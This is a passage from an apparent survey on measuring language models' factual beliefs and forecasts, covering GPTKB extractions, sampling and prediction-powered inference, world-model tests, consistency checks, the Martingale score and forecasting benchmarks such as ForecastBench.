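The largest model is the most truthful and the least correct because it said "I don't know" to 88 per cent of the 4,000 statements. Its result for the whole graph is also indirect, because Liu and colleagues saved computing by having the judge predict the 70B model's answers from the 7B model's internal activity. In their tests, this worked about as well as using the 70B model's own activity, but a judge that always predicted "I don't know" would also have matched 88 per cent of the 70B model's answers.

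The Gemma scores are strange too. A model that answered "true" or "false" at random would get about 0.25 for correctness, ten times Gemma 2B's score. Perhaps the model usually gave the same verdict on a real sentence and its altered versions, which scores zero.

### Extracting beliefs from a model

GraphEval can't find a belief about anything that DBpedia leaves out. Hu and colleagues' GPTKB project starts from the model instead:

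1. Ask the model for what it knows about one subject, as a list of triples.
2. Have the model pick out the names of people, places and other entities among the objects.
3. Ask about each new name in the same way, and repeat.
4. Merge relations, categories and entities that appear under more than one name.

The first run began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. After ten layers, it had collected 101 million statements from GPT-4o mini for about $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 for about $14,000. A third version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), also gives each entity a description to distinguish between names such as Munich the city and *Munich* the film. The paper does not name the source model.

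For each version, another language model compared about 1,000 randomly chosen statements with web search results.

| | GPTKB (2024) | v1.5 (2025) | 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| True (%) | 31 | 75.5 | 92.8 |
| Plausible (%) | 61 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Implausible or false (%) | 8 | 19.5 | 1.7 |
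| True when people checked (%) | – | 75 | 94.5 |

These figures don't measure progress in the models. Between the first two versions, the share of statements labelled true more than doubled, but so did the share labelled false, while the "plausible" label almost disappeared. This suggests the labelling changed as well as the beliefs. For the third version, the researchers also hid the subject's description from the automatic judge, and the share it called true fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent. Some statements in the earlier versions may therefore have failed only because the judge couldn't tell who or what they were about.

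*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Mining the Mind*, examines the GPT-4.1 statements more closely. It contrasts their 75 per cent accuracy with the model's 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and concludes that such tests make models look more accurate than they are. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because MMLU also tests reasoning and includes the right answer among the options, while the extraction makes the model produce every fact itself.

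They also collected 50 statements that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right one. For example, GPT-4.1 gave William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. Another 9 had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The last 9 had odd relations, probably because the merging step had combined relations that meant different things. Up to 18 per cent of these apparent errors may therefore come from the extraction rather than the model.

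As in SimpleQA, a nearly correct answer gets no credit. In the first GPTKB, for example, GPT-4o mini's count of Vannevar Bush's children was off by one.

Repeating an extraction doesn't produce the same list. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran smaller extractions, each limited to one topic, ten times each. GPT-4.1 mini produced a similar number of entities about ancient Babylon each time, around 1,670, but only a third of the combined entities from two runs appeared in both. Because the runs were similar in size, this means about half of one run's entities appeared in the other under exactly the same name. The overlap was greater for well-known entities and when the researchers counted near-identical names as matches.

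Some models never finished their runs. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced about 2.5 million statements about Babylon, mostly made up, while a complete run of GPT-4.1 mini produced about 11,700. A smaller model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name and treating each result as a new person. With models like these, the share of true statements depends heavily on when the evaluator stops the run.

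### Gaps in a knowledge graph

Looking up each extracted statement in a knowledge graph would take fewer resources than searching the web. But a statement missing from the graph may still be true, because no graph lists every true fact and some leave out whole kinds of fact. The first GPTKB, for example, contains 24,000 statements about people's hobbies, for which Wikidata has no relation.

Only 43 per cent of the entities in GPTKB v1.5 are in Wikidata, but web searches confirmed that 85 per cent exist. So at least 42 per cent of the entities are real but missing from Wikidata. An evaluator who treated every missing entity as an invention would conclude that GPT-4.1 had made up 57 per cent of them, although the searches left only 15 per cent unconfirmed.

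A graph can sometimes show that a statement missing from it is false. People have only one birthplace, so a graph that correctly lists Hawaii as Obama's birthplace rules out Chicago. This doesn't work for awards, jobs or film roles, because someone can have several and the graph may list only some of them. GraphEval's altered sentences have the same weakness. If the graph lists one of an actor's films and the random replacement happens to be another of that actor's films, the sentence labelled false is true, and a model that accepts it loses credit.

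Web searches also fail to settle some statements. So many statements in the first GPTKB were judged only plausible that its accuracy could be anywhere between 31 and 92 per cent.

The list of extracted beliefs is also incomplete, so a statement's absence from it doesn't prove that the model lacks the belief. Ghosh and colleagues chose 100 marriages that the extraction had recorded for only one spouse and asked GPT-4.1 directly about the other. It gave the missing name in 9 cases.

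### How many statements to check

Nobody can check 100 million statements by hand, but a small random sample gives a useful estimate. If people check n statements and find that a share p is true, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a sample of 400 statements, 75 per cent of them true, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or 4.2 percentage points, so the accuracy of the whole collection is probably between about 71 and 79 per cent. The size of the collection hardly matters, and 400 statements give almost the same precision for one million beliefs as for 100 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many statements.

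Comparing two models requires larger samples. If people check 400 statements from each model and find 75 per cent true for one and 79 per cent for the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the second model's higher score could easily be due to chance.

Estimates for small groups within a sample are even less certain. Ghosh and colleagues report that 72.7 per cent of GPT-4.1's statements about politics were true, 27.3 per cent were false and none were merely plausible. They suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate. But 8 true statements and 3 false ones would give exactly those percentages. If the sample was that small, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points, and the absence of plausible statements could be due to chance.

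The margin of error covers only random sampling, not labelling mistakes or the different list that another extraction would have produced. For GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues found that human checkers judged 75 per cent of 100 statements true, while the automatic judge accepted 75.5 per cent of 1,000. This agreement supports the judge less than it seems to, because the human figure has a margin of plus or minus 8.5 points.

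### Correcting automatic labels

An automatic judge can label far more statements than people can, but its mistakes don't cancel out just because there are more labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. For a share of true statements, the estimate is

judge's share in the large set + (people's share in the small set − judge's share in the small set)

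The part in brackets, called the rectifier, estimates the judge's bias. Suppose the judge accepts 70 per cent of 20,000 statements. People and the judge then both label another 400, chosen at random from the same collection. People find 77 per cent of them true, and the judge accepts 72 per cent. The judge is therefore about 5 points too strict, and the corrected estimate is 75 per cent. This is lower than 77 per cent because the judge accepted more of the 400 than of the 20,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of true statements.

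The margin of error depends mostly on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 40 of the 400 statements, with the judge rejecting 30 true ones and accepting 10 false ones, the margin is 3.1 points. Without the judge, people would have to check about 700 statements to get the same margin. If they disagree on 100 statements, with the judge rejecting 60 true ones and accepting 40 false ones, the judge's bias is the same but the margin is 4.9 points, which is worse than if the evaluator had ignored the judge.

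*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's labels according to how well they predict the human ones. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the two examples, the best weights are about 0.68 and 0.32.

| Method | 40 disagreements | 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 77.0 ± 4.1 | 77.0 ± 4.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 75.0 ± 3.1 | 75.0 ± 4.9 |
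| PPI++ | 75.6 ± 2.8 | 76.4 ± 3.9 |

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so mistakes like those the specialists made in Huang and colleagues' study would carry over into the result. The statements that people check must also be a random sample. If people check only easy statements, the rectifier measures the judge's bias only on those.

### Which facts count

An overall accuracy figure also depends on the weight given to each fact. Suppose a fifth of the facts in a collection are well known and the rest are obscure, but four fifths of users' questions are about the well-known ones. The well-known facts then carry a fifth of the weight if every fact counts equally, and four fifths if facts are weighted by how often users ask about them.

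| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on well-known facts (%) | 95 | 85 |
| Accuracy on obscure facts (%) | 50 | 60 |
| Average, every fact equal (%) | 59 | 65 |
| Average, weighted by users' questions (%) | 86 | 80 |

Model B has more true beliefs, but model A gives more people the right answer. Weighting facts by importance could put model B ahead again, for instance if the obscure facts included rare but dangerous drug interactions.

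It is less clear how much popularity affects accuracy in practice. Liu and colleagues found no strong correlation between a model's scores and page views for the relevant Wikipedia articles. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy held steady as the extraction moved further from its starting point, even though fewer of the entities were in Wikidata. In the first GPTKB, by contrast, the share of entities that web searches could confirm fell as the extraction moved further from its starting point. If a model is equally accurate on well-known and obscure facts, this choice of weights doesn't change its score.

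Counting every extracted statement equally also gives some topics more weight than others, depending largely on how many statements the model produces about each. Of the nationalities recorded in GPTKB v1.5, 31.5 per cent are American and 3.6 per cent are Indian, although Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population and Indians about 18 per cent. The 75 per cent figure therefore reflects GPT-4.1's beliefs about Americans more than its beliefs about Indians.

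This makes it hard to rank models by their open-ended output. Hu and colleagues compared three models on about 20,000 entities each, and web searches confirmed 38 per cent of GPT-4o mini's statements, 69 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78 per cent of GPT-4o's. Those gaps are too large to be sampling error, but the figures measure only precision, so a model that produced only a few obvious facts about each entity could score higher than all three.

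### A street map learned from taxi rides

Even a perfect list of true statements may not show how a model's beliefs fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In their main example, the states are Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and the moves are turns along its streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides, without showing them a map.

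An obvious test is whether each turn the model suggests is possible. The researchers use a variant of the game Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, to show why this test can mislead. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal unless that column is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, all seven moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

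The researchers prove that a model whose predictions are right in every position must have the rules exactly right. But a model can have the rules badly wrong and still predict correctly nearly all the time. Two different positions may allow the same moves for many turns before they differ, so a test has to look further ahead than the next move.

They propose two tests that do this:

- **Compression.** Two rides that end at the same intersection should leave the same onward routes open. If the model allows "east, then north" after one ride but not after the other, it is treating one place as two.
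- **Distinction.** Two rides that end at different intersections should leave different routes open. Suppose four short routes are possible from the first intersection but not from the second. If the model recognises three of them, its recall is 0.75. If it lists five routes as possible only from the first, and those three are the only correct ones, its precision is 0.6.

The random Connect 4 program gets a recall of zero on the distinction test, because it treats all positions alike.

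The taxi models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their suggested turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route between two points, and their internal activity seemed to encode the current location. The new tests showed that they were far from having the right map. The map reconstructed from each model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours. Models trained on the board game Othello and on logic puzzles also performed well but had incoherent structure.

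The compression test is strict about partly correct maps. When two rides reach the same intersection, any difference the model draws between them is an error, and a single error reduces the pair's score from 1 to 0. A model with one misplaced alley and a model with an invented bridge could therefore get the same score for a pair. The result also depends on a threshold, because a language model gives almost every continuation some probability and the evaluator must decide how much counts as allowing a turn. The researchers therefore tried several thresholds.

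### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers applied a different test to the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler described the shape of their orbits in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained it with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a transformer on orbits and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

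Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples. Many rules can fit a few data points, so the rule that a model extends to new cases shows what its earlier training has prepared it to learn. They trained the orbit model further on a small set of examples where the correct output was the force on the planet. A model that had already organised its predictions around gravity should have learned this easily. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that the orbit model's force predictions followed.

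The model predicted the planets' paths accurately, so its beliefs about where planets go were nearly right. But its implied beliefs about why they go there were wrong. It had no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics, and the law recovered from its force predictions made no physical sense.

The model may still have represented gravity despite the experiment's result, because a model could represent a force in a form that a little extra training can't reveal. The experiment also sets a high standard, since a model that had learned Kepler's description, which is a good approximation but doesn't mention forces, would have a partly correct picture of the solar system.

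*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the model failed. It notes that gravitational forces didn't emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and its subtitle, *Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*, suggests that the assumptions built into a model matter as well as the data. On this view, the failure results from how this particular model was built and trained, and a different design might learn more of the physics from the same orbits.

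### What carries over to large models

The artificial worlds show that a model can make accurate single predictions and still be wrong about the structure of the world. A model with a bad map can give good directions as long as the journeys resemble those it learned from. An evaluator who expects a model to meet unfamiliar conditions should therefore also test it under changed conditions, such as detours in the case of directions.

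The failures themselves apply less directly to large language models. The models that failed each learned from only one kind of sequence. A large language model's training data also includes street guides and physics textbooks, and the model can state the law of gravitation when asked. Neither this ability nor the orbit experiment shows whether it would use the law to predict an orbit.

The tests are also hard to apply outside an artificial world. To run the compression and distinction tests in full, the evaluator needs a list of the moves possible from every state, and nobody has such a list for history or medicine. Many facts, such as a person's date of birth, also don't involve moves between states the way directions on a street map do.

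An evaluator can apply part of the compression test without a complete map, because they often know that two descriptions refer to the same thing. The first GPTKB lists the river Elbe under five slightly different names, and GPT-4o mini gave its length as 1,094 km under three of them and 1,091 km under the other two. If both figures refer to the same measurement, at least one must be wrong. A strict test would fail the model for this inconsistency, although the figures differ by less than 0.3 per cent.

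## Consistency tests and forecasts that resolve later

Consistency checks like the one on the Elbe's length are especially useful for beliefs about the future, because an evaluator can't test the accuracy of those beliefs until the outcome is known. Before then, the evaluator can still test whether a model's credences are consistent with each other and whether the model revises them sensibly.

### Four consistency checks

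Probability theory limits the credences a system can hold in related claims. In the table, A is the claim that a party will win the next election, and B is the claim that taxes will rise within a year.

| Check | Requirement | Credences that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.7 in A, 0.5 in not-A |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same credence | 0.7 for "will win", 0.6 for "will be victorious" |
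| Conjunction | "A and B" gets no more than A or B alone | 0.7 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.5 in both |
| Conditional probability | A, times B if A is true, equals "A and B" | 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B if A is true, 0.3 in both |

In the last row, the credence in both should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. A violation shows that at least one of the credences must change, but not which one.

### Why inconsistency costs accuracy

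For any inconsistent set of credences, some consistent set is more accurate whatever the truth is. The next table compares the credences in the negation example with a consistent pair.

| Credence in A and in not-A | Total squared error if A is true | Total squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

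Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total by 0.02 in both cases, so the system can improve its score without learning anything about the election. If the two credences are the coordinates of a point, the possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both lie on the line where the coordinates add up to 1. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to that line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to either truth by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

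Suppose a set of credences is scored by adding up continuous, strictly proper scores, such as Brier scores. Then for every inconsistent set, some consistent set has a better total however things turn out, and no other set beats a consistent one in this way. James Joyce proved a general result of this kind in 1998, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* recounts, and Predd and colleagues proved this version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the argument to some scores that aren't sums.

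An older argument for consistency is that someone with inconsistent credences will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Language models have no money to lose, so the argument from accuracy suits them better.

The theorem doesn't show that consistent beliefs are true. A system with credences of 0.01 in A and 0.99 in not-A is consistent, but its total squared error is 1.96 if A is true, much worse than the 0.34 for the inconsistent pair.

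The theorem also guarantees a lower error only in total, not necessarily on each question. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. Winning by at least 5 per cent implies winning by at least 1 per cent, so it can't be more likely. The nearest consistent credences are 0.45 for both, which lower the total squared error by 0.105 if the candidate wins by between 1 and 5 per cent, and by 0.005 otherwise. But if the candidate loses, the squared error on the 1 per cent question rises from 0.16 to 0.20.

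### Inconsistent forecasters

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, assembled 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One question was whether Cavendish bananas' share of world banana exports would fall below half by 2035. The researchers measured how far a model's credences in a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For paraphrases, they took the largest difference between the credences for any two wordings. They also asked for forecasts of quantities that can move only one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, and checked whether the forecasts for successive years moved only in that direction.

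The check on conditional probability used Bayes' rule. The credence in A times the credence in B if A is true must equal the credence in B times the credence in A if B is true, because both products are the credence in "A and B". The table shows how often each model's violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8 | 12.5 |
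| One-way quantities | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The Bayes' rule figures aren't comparable with the others because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two products. A gap of 0.04 therefore counted as 0.2, while the negation check required an actual gap of 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain most of the paraphrase failures, because the researchers found less than a fifth as many large differences when they repeated identical questions.

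Consistency checks can reveal individual mistakes even in a system that performs extremely well overall. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning if neither king can castle. Yet doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6 per cent of such positions, and a few of these errors were very large.

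### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be accurate?

Fluri and colleagues didn't compare the forecasts with outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) made that comparison and also applied ten consistency checks. They used questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. Some came from forecasting sites, and a language model wrote the rest from news articles.

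They measured violations by arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from prices that don't fit together. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning and accepts bets at those odds, a trader can bet against both and profit whichever party wins. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee under a fixed set of trading rules. For credences of p in A and q in not-A, it is

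−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1 and score 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.04. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are off by 0.1, like the first pair, but they score 0.06 because the difference between a 1 per cent chance and an 11 per cent chance matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent.

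Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models. The next table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
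| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may work best because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but fails the conditional one because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and the researchers left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. More capable models may also be both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other. Errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to add information beyond a general measure of ability.

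The link between consistency and accuracy may not hold for beliefs about established facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a popular misconception could repeat it however the evaluator words the question.

### Making forecasts more consistent

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, removing it should improve forecasts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues replaced a forecaster's credences with the consistent ones a trader would use against it. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used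 for the correction, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 0.22. They trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and written reasoning on a group of related questions and then revise the forecasts. They compared this method with simpler ones by Brier score, calculated only on the original questions. In the table, negative changes are improvements, and the last column combines violations among answers that should add up to 1.

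| Method | Change in Brier score (%) | Change in violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3 | −86 |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6 | −42 |
| Nearest consistent credences | −2.8 | −100 |
| Language model without this training | +4.0 | −100 |

The last method removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The theorem allows this, because it guarantees only that some consistent set is better. Consistency explains only part of the trained model's success. When the model had no access to GPT-5.1's reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. The reasoning for one question often contained evidence relevant to another.

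### Predictable changes of mind

Rationality also limits how credences change over time. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today, so she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next change of mind. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test how models reason, without needing to know the right answers. They fit a line to many questions:

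change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale score, should be zero. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. Confident beliefs then tend to become more confident and doubtful ones more doubtful, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and predicting from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference would accept it. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the text and estimated the credence expressed at each step.

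With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews in which the researchers had told the model to stick to its initial view, an instruction meant to raise scores. With debate on forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

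The events and conference decisions had known outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare the scores with accuracy. On forecasts, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at a score of zero and slightly worse than 0.25 at a score of 0.04. They found no such relation for paper reviews and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy against. The forecasting result is a correlation between setups, so it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

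A good Martingale score doesn't require good reasoning. A model that never changed its credences would get a perfect score of zero, despite being completely entrenched. Useful reasoning can also get a bad score if the starting credences are too cautious. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to events that happen 80 per cent of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20 per cent of the time, then corrects these to 0.8 and 0.2. Its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its Martingale score is 2. An evaluator who finds a positive score should therefore check, where outcomes are available, whether the changes made the credences more or less accurate.

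### Scoring forecasts after the event

Forecasting benchmarks collect probabilities before an event and score them once the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that keeps adding questions. Half of each round is now market questions, which come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people bet on events, so the price of a bet serves as the traders' estimate of the event's probability. The other half is dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics and share prices.

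Prophet Arena works similarly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes tests on more than 1,300 resolved events, scored for accuracy, calibration and economic value. The models expressed uncertainty fairly well but were weak at combining information, and at foresight when an event was close to resolving.

Forecasters often answer different questions, so a plain average of Brier scores can favor whoever got the easier ones. ForecastBench's main leaderboard adjusts market questions by subtracting the squared error of the market price:

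adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Suppose lower scores are better, and one forecaster scores 0.05 on questions where the market scores 0.04, while another scores 0.18 on questions where the market scores 0.20. Subtracting the market's score gives 0.01 for the first forecaster and −0.02 for the second, so the second did better relative to the market despite having the worse plain score. Where no suitable market price exists, an evaluator can use the scores of everyone who answered to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability together.

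ForecastBench then converts the result to a Brier Index, on which Epoch AI, a research group, says 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, gives the formula for market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average Brier score, about 0.077 in August 2026. It changes as questions resolve, which can change a forecaster's index even when their forecasts stay the same. Between April and August, the index for a group of human forecasters from 2024 fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because C had risen by more than a third. Comparisons across dates should therefore use the adjusted score.

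The adjustment also slightly favors forecasters who answer harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.03, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.02.

These scores give no direct credit for a near miss. If the question is whether inflation will exceed 3 per cent, a forecaster who expected 2.9 per cent and one who expected 1 per cent could both answer no. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add quantile questions, in which forecasters give values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The answers would show how far off a forecast was.

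### Keeping the answers out

The safest way to ensure a model hasn't seen the answer is to ask before anyone knows it, as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena do, but the evaluator then has to wait. ForecastBench keeps new entries off its main leaderboard for 50 days because *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that reliable estimates take about that long.

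Researchers who want faster results use past questions and try to hide the outcomes from the model. Yuan and colleagues chose questions released after GPT-5.1's training data ended. They also restricted its web searches to pages published and last updated before each question's release, and blocked prediction markets. These precautions depend on accurate dates for the pages and the training data.

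A benchmark can also give a model so much information that it no longer measures the model's own beliefs. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. According to Dominus, the benchmark's baseline models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A model's score on market questions may therefore mostly reflect what traders believed.

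### AI systems against human forecasters

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are the standard human comparison. They still led ForecastBench in October 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters also outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons on the forecasting site Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one lead wasn't statistically significant. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

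The gap closed sooner on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI led the main leaderboard and ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

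The institute described the results as closer to parity than to an AI lead. The test comparing Cassi with the superforecasters found no significant difference (p = 0.41), but this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The human data are limited to 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Cassi answered different questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for question difficulty.

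Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favor systems with fast access to data, and that with many AI entries, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline.

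AI systems have also beaten people answering the same questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, treats recent tournament results as exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

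The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. These systems usually combine several language models with web searches, so their scores don't measure the ability of any single model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

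### Beliefs that never resolve

Some beliefs will never get a score of this kind. The date of the historian's letter may never be found. A forecast of what will happen if a party wins the election can't be checked if the party loses. Even if the party wins and share prices then fall, that doesn't settle whether the victory caused the fall. Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict. If a government prevents a shortage because it was warned, the warning looks like a mistake.

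Other beliefs resolve too late for the outcomes to be useful. Paleka and colleagues built a test for these from 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and 3,000 consistency checks that evaluators can run immediately. Evaluators can also use the checks to find contradictions among beliefs that may never resolve, but the checks can't distinguish a true set of beliefs from one that is false but consistent.

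A good forecasting record is only weak evidence about such beliefs, because skill varies even between types of forecast. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions before they did so on market questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Benchmarks also favor questions that are easy to resolve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes them for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which have little bearing on most decisions.

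When evaluators can't check a belief directly, they can test a model on similar questions whose answers they know. For example, to test its beliefs about when undated letters were written, they could remove the dates from other letters of the same period and ask the model to supply them. The errors would show how well it judges handwriting and contents, provided it hadn't seen the letters in training. But people tend to date formal letters more often than hurried notes, so the model might do worse on the letters that are actually undated.

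## Comparing systems without an answer key

A historian who has no dated letters to test AI systems on can still compare the dates that several systems give for undated letters. If two systems disagree about a letter, at least one is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the date is right if they rarely make the same mistakes.

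### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose three systems judge whether each letter dates from before 1900, and half of the letters do. The first and second systems agree on 74 per cent of the letters, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. If the systems make their mistakes independently, we can work out each one's accuracy from these figures.

Let a and b be the accuracies of the first two systems. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

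agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

It helps to replace each accuracy with a number that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let x = 2a − 1, and define y and z in the same way for the second and third systems. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = xy

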